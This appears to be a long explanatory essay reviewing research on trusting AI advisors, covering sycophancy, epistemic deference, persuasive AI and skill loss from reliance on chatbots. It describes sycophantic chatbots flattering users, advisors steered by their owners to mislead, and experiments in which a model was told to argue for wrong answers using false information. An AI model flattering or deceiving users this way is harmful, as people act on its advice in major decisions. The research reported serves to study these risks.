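Several experiments suggest that people prefer sycophantic AI. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to return to it. Rathje and colleagues' participants consistently chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. If users have this preference, companies that compete for them have a reason to leave sycophancy uncorrected or make it worse.

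Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite when they offered people even more sycophancy than usual. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, although that difference could be due to chance.

The findings are compatible because the researchers offered people different alternatives. People prefer agreement to opposition, but they don't want unlimited flattery, and today's chatbots may already flatter them about as much as they like. A corrected chatbot would agree when the user was right and say so when the user was wrong. None of these experiments let people choose between that chatbot and the default, or followed them long enough to see whether good advice eventually led them to prefer it.

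The choice matters because people act on what chatbots tell them. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 44.1% of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 17.8% said they had followed its advice in a major decision such as leaving a job or a partner. Companies could let users set how much a chatbot challenges them, but the people who most need to hear an objection may be the least likely to ask for one. Even someone who does ask could change their mind later, as the man with the café might if he turned the setting on while drawing up his plans and the chatbot kept bringing up the rent.

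## When is it reasonable to believe an AI advisor?

It is reasonable to believe an AI advisor when there is good evidence that it is usually right about questions of that kind and that nobody is steering its answers. Sounding convincing is poor evidence of either. But people mostly consult advisors about things they can't check, and in experiments they went on believing a bad advisor until somebody showed them its mistakes.

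Everyone has to rely on other people for some of their beliefs. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment, so even these experts had to take much of it on trust. Hardwig concluded that deferring, or believing something because a trusted source says so, can be more rational than thinking for oneself, because a layperson who judged everything personally would end up with crude and untested beliefs. If he is right, people can't follow Kant's ideal of using their own understanding on every subject, and they need some way to decide whom to believe about the rest.

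### Should an expert's word replace one's own reasons?

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that once someone recognises an authority on a question, the authority's belief should replace the person's own reasons instead of being one more reason to weigh. Philosophers call this view preemptionism.

The main argument for believing an advisor concerns track records. Suppose a patient is right 60% of the time about whether a mole is harmless, a dermatologist is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 moles, they will disagree about 42. The dermatologist will be right about 36 of those and the patient about 6. If the patient always accepts the dermatologist's view, she will be right about 90 moles. If she overrules the dermatologist in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right about only 75.

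But the patient's own opinion is still useful evidence. When the two agree, they are right 93% of the time (54 moles out of 58), and when they disagree, the dermatologist is right 86% of the time (36 out of 42). A patient who had discarded her own opinion would be 90% confident in both cases. She would give the same answers, but she wouldn't know when a second opinion would help most. This favours the rival "total evidence" view, on which people give an expert's word a lot of weight but consider it together with everything else they know.

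Jennifer Lackey's objection to preemptionism is more serious. If an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons, the person has no defence against a bad authority. If a doctor who has been right for years tells a patient to take ten times the dose printed on the packet, the patient can't use the printed dose as a reason to doubt the doctor, because under preemptionism the doctor's word replaces that reason. People who grow up in a cult or a corrupt community are in a worse position, because they learned whom to trust from the people they ought to doubt.

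A preemptionist can reply that people use their own judgement to choose an authority and can stop trusting it if it says something absurd. This reply is sensible, but it concedes much of preemptionism. If the packet is a reason to stop trusting the doctor about the dose, then the doctor's word never fully replaced the packet as evidence. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a general tension of this kind between using evidence to identify an authority and believing that authority on trust.

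### Can an AI be an authority?

Rico Hauswald, who introduced the idea of "artificial epistemic authorities", thinks that some AI systems may qualify. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees, arguing that something is an authority if it is more reliable than the user in some domain and able to help, even if it has no beliefs or intentions. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) disagrees. It denies that an AI can have genuine expertise, and that accurate predictions could give people a duty to rely on one.

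This dispute matters less than it may seem for deciding whether to believe an answer. It is reasonable to believe a thermometer that has passed its tests, even though it has no expertise. But a thermometer measures only temperature, while a chatbot will answer questions about tax, grief and the causes of the First World War, and its accuracy on one of these subjects is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

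Lange argues that the objections to preemptionism become stronger when the authority is an AI. Because the system is so often right, users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It also doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt, so users lack some of the signs that would tell them a human expert was struggling. Many systems give a verdict without reasons, so a doctor who adopts the verdict gives up her own reasons and gets none in return. This last objection applies more to software that classifies X-rays than to chatbots. Chatbots will keep giving reasons when asked, but those reasons may persuade people even when they are bad.

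Lange proposes that a user should defer to the system unless the question lies outside the domain in which it has proved itself, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or she has evidence that the system probably hasn't considered. Lange presents this as a total evidence view. In ordinary cases it looks much like preemptionism, since a user who finds none of these exceptions defers. It differs in that she has to keep her own reasons in mind to notice an exception, which would also protect the patient with the packet.

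Few current systems meet this standard, as Lange acknowledges. The closest are narrow tools, such as medical imaging systems that have undergone rigorous clinical validation. A general chatbot fails the first condition on many questions people ask it, such as whether to leave a job, because nobody has tested how good its advice on them is. The fourth condition is also harder to apply than it seems. Lange suggests that a user who has evidence the AI overlooked could give it to the AI and ask again, but a sycophantic chatbot may change its answer even if the evidence is weak.

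### How can a novice recognise the real expert?

Lange's rule assumes that users can tell which advisors are reliable. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could know this when two experts disagree and the novice lacks the knowledge to judge between them. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) extends the problem to AI "pseudoexperts", since people must now also decide which of those to rely on.

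Of the evidence a novice can use to judge an advisor, skill in argument loses the most value when the advisor argues better than any human. A novice who can't follow the technical details may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other struggles, and reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman already thought this inference delicate, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. An AI that can out-argue world-champion debaters on either side of a question will win whether it is right or wrong, so a novice learns almost nothing from seeing it win.

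Agreement among experts still counts, but Goldman stressed that an extra opinion is useful only if the person giving it might have disagreed. A thousand followers who believe whatever their guru says add nothing to his word. The same condition applies when someone asks a chatbot the question again in a new window or consults a second chatbot trained on much the same text.

Credentials depend on other people's ability to assess an expert. The nearest equivalents for an AI are test results and outside audits, which are useful if the examiners compare its answers with known facts. Examiners who judged it by how well it explained itself would be as easy to mislead as anyone else.

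Evidence that an AI advisor is biased, such as a commission on the fund it recommends, is still useful when the advisor is eloquent, because eloquence doesn't remove its owner's motive to mislead. Such evidence can be hard to find, since users don't see the owner's instructions to a chatbot.

Track records hold up best as evidence about an AI advisor, and Goldman thought they might be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice who can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse prediction can still check whether the eclipse happens, and an AI's eloquence can't change the outcome. But this test only works on subjects where predictions come true or fail within a reasonable time, and someone has to record the results.

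*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees with Goldman that novices shouldn't try to settle the experts' dispute themselves, but doubts that judging the experts' reliability will dependably lead novices to a better justified view. If so, novices will sometimes do best to admit they don't know.

### How much is an endorsement worth?

How much an AI advisor's answer should change someone's mind depends on whether the advisor is honest. Suppose an investor asks whether a certain fund charges lower fees than the one she owns, and she starts out 50% sure that it does. An honest advisor gives the right answer 95% of the time, while a steered advisor always says yes because its owner sells the fund. If the advisor says yes, she should be 95% confident if she knows it is honest, but still only 50% confident if she knows it is steered, because it would have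 said yes either way.

Among 2,000 investors in her position, the new fund would be cheaper for 1,000 and not for the other 1,000. If every advisor is honest, 950 of the first group would hear a correct yes and 50 of the second group would hear a mistaken one. The new fund is therefore cheaper for 950 of the 1,000 investors who hear yes, so each of those 1,000 should be 95% confident that it is cheaper for her.

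Suppose instead that only 80% of the advisors are honest. They serve 1,600 of the investors, and they correctly say yes to 760 and mistakenly say yes to 40. The steered advisors say yes to all of the other 400, which is correct for 200 and wrong for 200. Altogether, 1,200 investors hear yes, and that answer is correct for 960 of them, or 80%. The table includes the same calculation for when half the advisors are honest and half are steered.

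| Chance that the advisor is honest | Investors who hear a correct yes | Investors who hear a mistaken yes | Confidence after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| 80% | 760 + 200 = 960 | 40 + 200 = 240 | 80% |
| 50% | 475 + 500 = 975 | 25 + 500 = 525 | 65% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule. If *h* is the chance that the advisor is honest, the chance of hearing yes is 0.95*h* + (1 − *h*) when the fund is cheaper and 0.05*h* + (1 − *h*) when it isn't. Since the investor began at 50%, her new confidence is the first chance divided by the sum of the two, which simplifies to (1 − 0.05*h*) / (2 − *h*). Setting *h* to 1, 0.8 and 0.5 gives 95%, 80% and 65%.

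The formula does not include eloquence, and a brilliant argument should raise an investor's confidence only if true answers are more likely than false ones to come with one. Suppose 30% of the advisors' yeses come with a brilliant argument, whether the advisor is honest or steered and whether the yes is right or wrong. In the case where 80% of yeses are true, 360 investors would hear a yes with a brilliant argument, and the yes would be true for 288 of them, which is still 80%.

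A "no" would be much more informative. A steered advisor never says no, so anyone who hears it is dealing with an honest advisor and can be 95% sure that the fund isn't cheaper, even if half of all advisors are steered. This is why people rightly take notice when a salesman advises them against buying.

The example also shows what an investor gains from checking. Suppose she starts out 80% sure the advisor is honest, then reads the fees in the official documents and finds that its yes was wrong. Of the 240 investors who hear a mistaken yes, only 40 have an honest advisor, so her trust should fall from 80% to about 17%. Another yes from the same advisor on a similar question would then justify only about 54% confidence that the answer is right. If the first yes had turned out to be right, her trust would have barely changed, to 79%, because steered advisors say yes to good funds too.

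These figures depend on how common steered advisors are, which nobody knows. A real company would also be subtler than to have its chatbot always give the same answer. It could leave the chatbot honest about almost everything and steer people on a single subject, in which case a good record on other subjects would be misleading.

### What if an AI could argue convincingly for anything?

People have some reason to be moved by a compelling argument as long as true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that AI could remove this reason. Suppose people find 60% of the arguments they hear for true claims compelling, and 20% of the arguments for false claims. Someone who is 50% confident in a claim and hears a compelling argument for it should then be 75% confident. If AI made 95% of the arguments compelling for true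 and false claims alike, hearing a compelling argument should leave that person at 50%.

*Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (McKenna, 2026) explains how Deller reaches this conclusion. Developers can train AI to persuade because people can tell when an argument has persuaded them. They often can't train it for truth in the same way, because people increasingly won't know enough to judge whether its claims are true. AI will therefore learn to argue persuasively for any conclusion, and many of the persuasive arguments in circulation will be bad. An argument's persuasiveness will then no longer indicate that it is good.

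The result is what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If a wall looks red and someone then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. Deller argues that the spread of highly persuasive AI-generated arguments would similarly undermine the warrant for beliefs that people form through argument. Warrant is roughly what a true belief needs to count as knowledge, so even people who had been persuaded of the truth would not know it.

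Deller's claim is about how common bad arguments become, so it is compatible with people having always gained knowledge from arguments, even though a clever one could have fooled them. He illustrates the claim with diamonds. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conducted heat. Moissanite, a different gem, also passes that test, but this hardly mattered until factories began to mass-produce it in the 1990s. After that, a stone that passed could easily be moissanite, so even the owner of a real diamond could no longer rely on the test.

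McKenna agrees that arguments could lose their value as evidence but thinks their number alone would be enough to cause this. An AI that argued only as well as a capable person could still produce more arguments, on every side of every issue, than anyone could examine. Since many of the conclusions would contradict one another, many of the arguments would have to be bad. McKenna points out that intellectuals already argue persuasively for incompatible conclusions, and suggests that this is tolerable because people produce arguments slowly. McKenna's version is more convincing than Deller's in one respect, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive AI will become.

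The best reply to both is that people can do more to check a claim than consider the arguments for it. In the diamond story itself, jewellers added an electrical test because most moissanite conducts electricity and most diamonds don't. An investor can look up a fund's fees, and an engineer can load a model bridge until it breaks. The 95% in the investor's example came from how often honest advisors are right, not from the quality of an argument. Someone can measure that rate by comparing the advisors' past answers with the facts.

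In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford offers a more optimistic version of the reply. He expects that if models become unreliable, people will trust them less, and he thinks pessimists wrongly assume that nothing will correct misplaced trust.

The reply works well for fees and bridges, but no experiment will settle whether a war was just, and people often have only arguments to go on. Deller's argument is therefore strongest on moral, philosophical and many political questions. Even on factual questions, a website that repeats what a chatbot wrote can't independently confirm it. Stafford's version also requires people to notice when an advisor is unreliable, and recent experiments suggest that they often don't.

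### Do people learn which advisor to trust?

People learn whether an advisor is reliable if somebody tells them the right answers, and hardly at all otherwise. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard, and people in the first two experiments got only 49% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

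In the first three experiments, the researchers told the advisor, GPT-4.5, to argue for a particular answer, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. In the fifth conversation, the AI always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it persuaded them.

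| Participant's first answer to the last question | Did they learn the correct answers? | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Correct and confident (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Correct and confident (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still talked 48% of people out of a correct answer that they had typically held with about 95% confidence. For the good advisor, the figure was 38%. People didn't distinguish between the two advisors, but there is no sign that they preferred the bad one, since the gap could easily be due to chance.

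Feedback made a large difference but did not fully protect people. In the first experiment, the AI that had been wrong every time still persuaded 61% of participants on a question they were unsure about. When a question has only two answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the opposite of what it recommends. Few participants seem to have thought of this. Feedback also made an advisor with a good record more dangerous when it was wrong. In the third experiment, that advisor talked 67% of participants who had received feedback out of a correct answer they were confident in, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback and so couldn't be sure its record was good.

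People trusted the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, the AI won 83% of the disagreements in the first conversation, while human advisors won 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems begins high and falls only when people see evidence of mistakes. This supports Stafford's view that trust can correct itself, but only if people see that evidence.

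The design removed some clues that people might use in ordinary life. In the first four conversations, every advisor agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so a participant without feedback could spot a bad advisor only from the quality of its arguments. People seem to have noticed something, because in the early conversations they were harder to persuade of false answers than of true ones. But those who had resisted a false answer trusted the advisor just as much the next time. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

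Knowing the answer helped people resist a misleading AI more than knowing the subject did. When Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments, the AI was about equally good at arguing for true and false answers to people who were 50% confident. Among people who were 90% confident, it did about 17 percentage points better when it argued for the truth, mainly because people who were already right were harder to sway when they were more confident. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the AI, though those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat better at it. Even among answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

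Participants who realised that the AI was often wrong couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, they thought it was about equally likely that the AI was making honest mistakes and that it had been told to mislead them. The cause affects what they should do next, because an AI that was told to mislead them may be wrong only where its owner has money at stake, while honest mistakes are no more likely there than elsewhere.

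These experiments probably exaggerate how easily people are misled. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, the questions didn't matter to them personally, and the conversations usually lasted only a minute or two. The participants in the experiments without feedback were all students at one American university. Someone who uses the same chatbot for a year will catch it making mistakes about things they know well. But like these participants, they may treat each mistake as an isolated slip and trust the chatbot just as much about things they don't know.

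People may never get feedback on personal questions, so they have to choose an advisor by other means. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people three AI advisors for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. People most often chose the advisor that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour, picking it 40% of the time. This is a fairly good sign, because it suggests people weren't just looking for agreement. But an advisor can share someone's values and still be wrong about what will happen if they take the promotion. People also became more cautious as the stakes rose. They rejected all three advisors 12% of the time when the AI would only be consulted, compared with 38% when it would act on their behalf.

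### Fewer people say "I don't know"

When there is no good way to judge an advisor, it can be best to leave the question open. AI advice seems to make people much less willing to do so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the AI's advice would nearly always be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

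In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI, but only 3% of the time when they could ask for the AI's advice. A later experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. People without AI got 28% of answers right and were 29.6% confident on average, which is almost perfect calibration. With AI available, they got 10% right and were 75.9% confident.

Participants weren't foolish to follow the advice, since the questions were a trap. Newer models than the one in the experiments answered many of the same questions correctly, so in ordinary life someone who asked an AI might well have been right to stop saying "I don't know". The experiments can't show how often AI advice leaves people worse off, but they show that participants didn't adjust when the advice was bad. Nobody told them the correct answers, so, like the participants without feedback in the experiments by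 Jones and colleagues, they had little chance to find out that it was bad.

Putting money at stake helped a little. In three of the experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the two where people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked it less often and gave more correct answers. But even when the researchers reminded them of the stakes before every question, people with access to AI declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

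In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen whether or not people wanted it, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when no AI answer appeared.

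## Does relying on an AI weaken people's own thinking?

Relying on an AI for as little as ten minutes can leave people worse at a task when they next do it alone, especially if the AI gave them the answers. But the evidence that people miss a chance to learn is much stronger than the evidence that they lose abilities they already had, and few researchers have followed anyone for longer than a month.

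People use "dependence" to mean several different things. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet depends on it only weakly, because she could do the sums by hand. A taxi driver who once knew the city but has followed a satnav for ten years may have lost a skill through disuse. A new driver who has used a satnav since the first day may never have acquired the skill. Some medical educators call this "never-skilling" when it happens to trainee doctors who use AI. The two drivers would be equally lost if the satnav failed, but a researcher would need tests of the experienced driver from before and after the ten years, and a comparison of the new driver with people who learned the streets without a satnav.

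### Taking the AI away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments in which some participants lost access to an AI without warning. In two of them, American adults solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some worked alone, while others had GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 had already been given the solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 problems they lost the AI, and everyone did three more. The other experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test, and removed the AI after five questions. The table shows how people did on the last three questions.

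| Experiment | People | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI, so the exclusions removed more of the weak participants from the group without AI. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they screened people before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

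Skipped questions made up about half of the gap in each experiment, and wrong answers made up the other half. Liu and colleagues conclude that AI reduces persistence as well as performance. They suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. That is plausible, but some participants may simply have been annoyed, because they earned nothing extra for correct answers and had just lost a tool that made a dull task easy. In the repeated fractions experiment, the difference in skipping could also be due to chance.

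In that experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well on a test before the AI appeared, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were just worse at fractions, though they may have cared less. The 37 people who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who were never offered it. Since neither group used AI, that difference presumably reflects the kind of person who chooses not to use AI when it is available.

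In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school maths students either no AI, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, or a version with instructions designed to protect learning. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot got grades 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the protective version got grades 127% higher. Once the AI was taken away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The protective instructions largely prevented this harm, but the advantage those students had during practice did not carry over.

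Most students with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer, according to PsyPost, and its answers were right only 51% of the time. Some of the harm may therefore have come from students copying wrong answers, which a newer model would give much less often. But better models won't necessarily remove the problem, because the AI in the fractions experiments had the correct solutions and people still did worse after using it.

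Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers, most with years of experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Half had an AI that could write the complete solution. The AI group was not significantly faster, and on a quiz that everyone then took without AI, it averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. According to Anthropic, the largest gap was on debugging, or finding where code goes wrong and why. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

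The programmers' quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on what they asked the AI for. Those who mostly had it write or fix the code averaged between 24% and 39%, depending on how they used it, while those who used it to understand the code averaged between 65% and 86%. Some in the higher-scoring group had the AI write all the code and then asked it questions about the result. The individual averages are shaky because the 26 people were sorted into six patterns of use, with about four people in each. But the same contrast appeared among the people solving fractions and in the essay experiment, where college students who asked for explanations still had an advantage a week later.

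None of this shows that anyone lost a skill. The programmers had never known Trio, and the school students were still learning the maths. The adults solving fractions come closest to showing a loss, since those who took answers from the AI scored 11 points lower at the end than on the test at the start, while people without AI held steady. But ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. They had more likely stopped trying, or missed the practice that helped the others maintain their performance.

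### Do the effects last?

Skills would take months or years to fade from disuse, so experiments that could detect the loss are slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which found signs that doctors became worse at performing colonoscopies without AI after they had worked with it. It is one of the few studies of people who had already mastered a skill. Because it was observational, something else that changed in the clinics could explain the decline.

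Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed those items with GPT-4o, which was prompted with instructions adapted from the conspiracy experiments, and judged new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 finished and passed the attention checks.

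Talking with the AI raised participants' accuracy on the news items they discussed by 21 percentage points. But on the new items they judged right afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week four than in the first session. They became worse at spotting fake news, while their accuracy on real news hardly changed.

Every participant used the AI, so there is no way to tell how they would have done without it. They may also have grown bored by the third session. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used the AI that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, and that fall could be due to chance. This is the better measure of a lasting skill because it leaves out any tiredness from the conversations. The safest conclusion is that being corrected for a month did not teach people to spot fakes. The kind of conversation that best corrects a particular false belief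 may therefore do little to help someone judge the next claim.

All these experiments used models that are now out of date. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, or between shorter and longer studies. This is some reason to think the older results still apply, but those two versions are much more alike than either is to a current system that can complete a day's work on its own. A better model makes fewer mistakes for people to copy, but it also leaves them less to do themselves.

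### Accepting answers without scrutiny

People can stop thinking about a question even when they are still able to answer it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool but stays in charge of the reasoning.

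Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents but costs five. Participants could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked, and the researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

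In the first experiment, people without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they submitted that answer about 80% of the time. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77% compared with 65% for people without AI, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

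The 80% figure exaggerates how much people surrendered, because many of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% without the AI to 31.5% when it was wrong is a better measure of the harm. If the AI was right half the time, people with access to it would have averaged about 51%, slightly more than people without it. It would have had to be wrong on about 64% of the puzzles to make people less accurate overall. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since the AI may well be the better reasoner. But people were also more confident with an AI that was wrong half the time, which is harder to defend.

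People caught more of the AI's mistakes when they had a reason to. In the third experiment, the researchers paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they got from the AI, compared with 20% for the others. So at least some people who accept a wrong answer could spot the error if they made the effort. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild", where people have more at stake than 20 cents but seldom learn so quickly that they were wrong.

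### Borrowed beliefs and borrowed judgements

An answer about the world, unlike the answer to a puzzle, can go on to shape what a person thinks about other things. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines belief offloading as using an outside source, deliberately or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. In the full form, someone adopts a belief partly because of what the AI told them, reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so long after the conversation.

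In one psychological model, people's beliefs form a network with the evidence for them and people's sense of what others think. A change in one belief spreads to others, and it spreads furthest when that belief has many strong connections. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his town's new cycle lanes have hurt local shops, and he signs a petition against the lanes. When the council says that a bus lane would help the shops, he doesn't believe it, because he thinks the council was wrong about the cycle lanes. Soon he doubts its figures on air pollution too. If he later learns that the shops are doing better than before, he may change his mind about the cycle lanes but still distrust the council, having forgotten how his distrust began.

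Guingrich and colleagues present this as theory and have not tested it. The man could also have got the same idea from a newspaper or a neighbour, and everyone has to borrow most of their beliefs. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI composes its own framing of the question as well as passing on beliefs that people already hold. That seems true, but a good columnist does it too. It matters more whether the source is reliable and whether the man remembers enough about where the belief came from to revise it.

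People also hand over decisions about their own lives. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated system to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could lead users to distorted beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them, and came back for the next message across 50 to 100 exchanges.

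Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements, which includes systematically leaving moral questions to the AI, and about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential for distorted actions. Mild potential for each kind of distortion appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2,100 would mean about 48,000 a day.

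These figures measure what could go wrong in a conversation, and the researchers could seldom see what the user did next. They couldn't tell whether someone who asked for a script had lost the ability to write such a message, had never had it, or was just tired. The classifier was itself a Claude model, and two of the four researchers work for the company that sells it. But users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained on approval would have little reason to discourage them.

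### Writing and calculators

The worry that relying on a tool weakens people's thinking is at least as old as Plato. In his *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that people will become forgetful because they will rely on written marks, and that they will seem wise without being so. He was probably right about memory, since few people today could recite an epic poem. But writing also let people compare arguments side by side, find mistakes in them and build on the work of strangers, and hardly anyone would give it up to get the memory back. Socrates also complained that a text can't answer questions and gives every reader the same words, but a chatbot can answer questions and adapt its replies to the reader.

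Calculators displaced skills that few people miss, such as long division and looking up logarithms. If AI is like a calculator, testing people without it is a bit like testing an accountant without paper. Losing 6 points of unaided accuracy on fractions would be a small loss compared with the benefit of getting nearly every answer right with a tool people always carry.

People can also put the effort they save into more valuable work. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, a November 2026 survey, found that programmers who use AI read less documentation and learn new programming languages less often or more superficially, but get better at designing software and directing AI agents. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) describes a similar shift, based on 13 interviews about junior developers. In 12 of them, juniors no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to write a piece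 of code, and their remaining questions were about the business and the overall design. Most interviewees also thought that they learned less deeply with AI. People are poor judges of their own learning, so neither the improvement in design nor the loss of depth is certain.

These are strong reasons not to treat every lost skill as a harm, but the comparison with calculators is less reassuring about beginners. Schools generally teach children arithmetic before letting them use calculators freely, because later subjects build on it. Liu and colleagues argue that someone who has never understood fractions will struggle with algebra even if a machine can do every sum.

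*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) argues that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines never caused the decline in retained knowledge that it finds with generative AI. Its explanation, much like Yang and colleagues', is that people can hand a chatbot the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. A student could ask a chatbot to do only the arithmetic, so the difference depends partly on how people use the tool. But a chatbot, unlike a calculator, can also offer to do the reasoning.

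### Which skills can people not safely give up?

Sharma and colleagues sensibly suggest that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge things by their own values or to act on those values. By this test, a sailor with GPS can safely forget how to navigate by the stars, but he still has to notice if his GPS route leads towards rocks. The more someone relies on an advisor, the more important it is to be able to tell when the advisor is wrong.

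Checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it. Suppose a chatbot tells a borrower that the interest on a £200,000 mortgage at 5% will be £8,300 in the first month. She can catch the mistake without knowing how banks calculate repayments. 5% of £200,000 is £10,000 a year, or a little over £800 a month, so the chatbot has put the decimal point in the wrong place. But she has to understand percentages and be willing to do the check. The experiments on fractions and puzzles suggest that people may lose the willingness to try well before they lose the ability.

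In harder subjects, people usually learn to check answers by doing the work themselves, so those who most need to check an AI may have had the least practice. The programmers without AI learned to debug by fixing their own mistakes. Those with AI fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill they would need most if the AI wrote faulty code. Hamsa Bastani, who led the school experiment, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who rely on AI may never "build those fundamental skills to be able to use these tools effectively".

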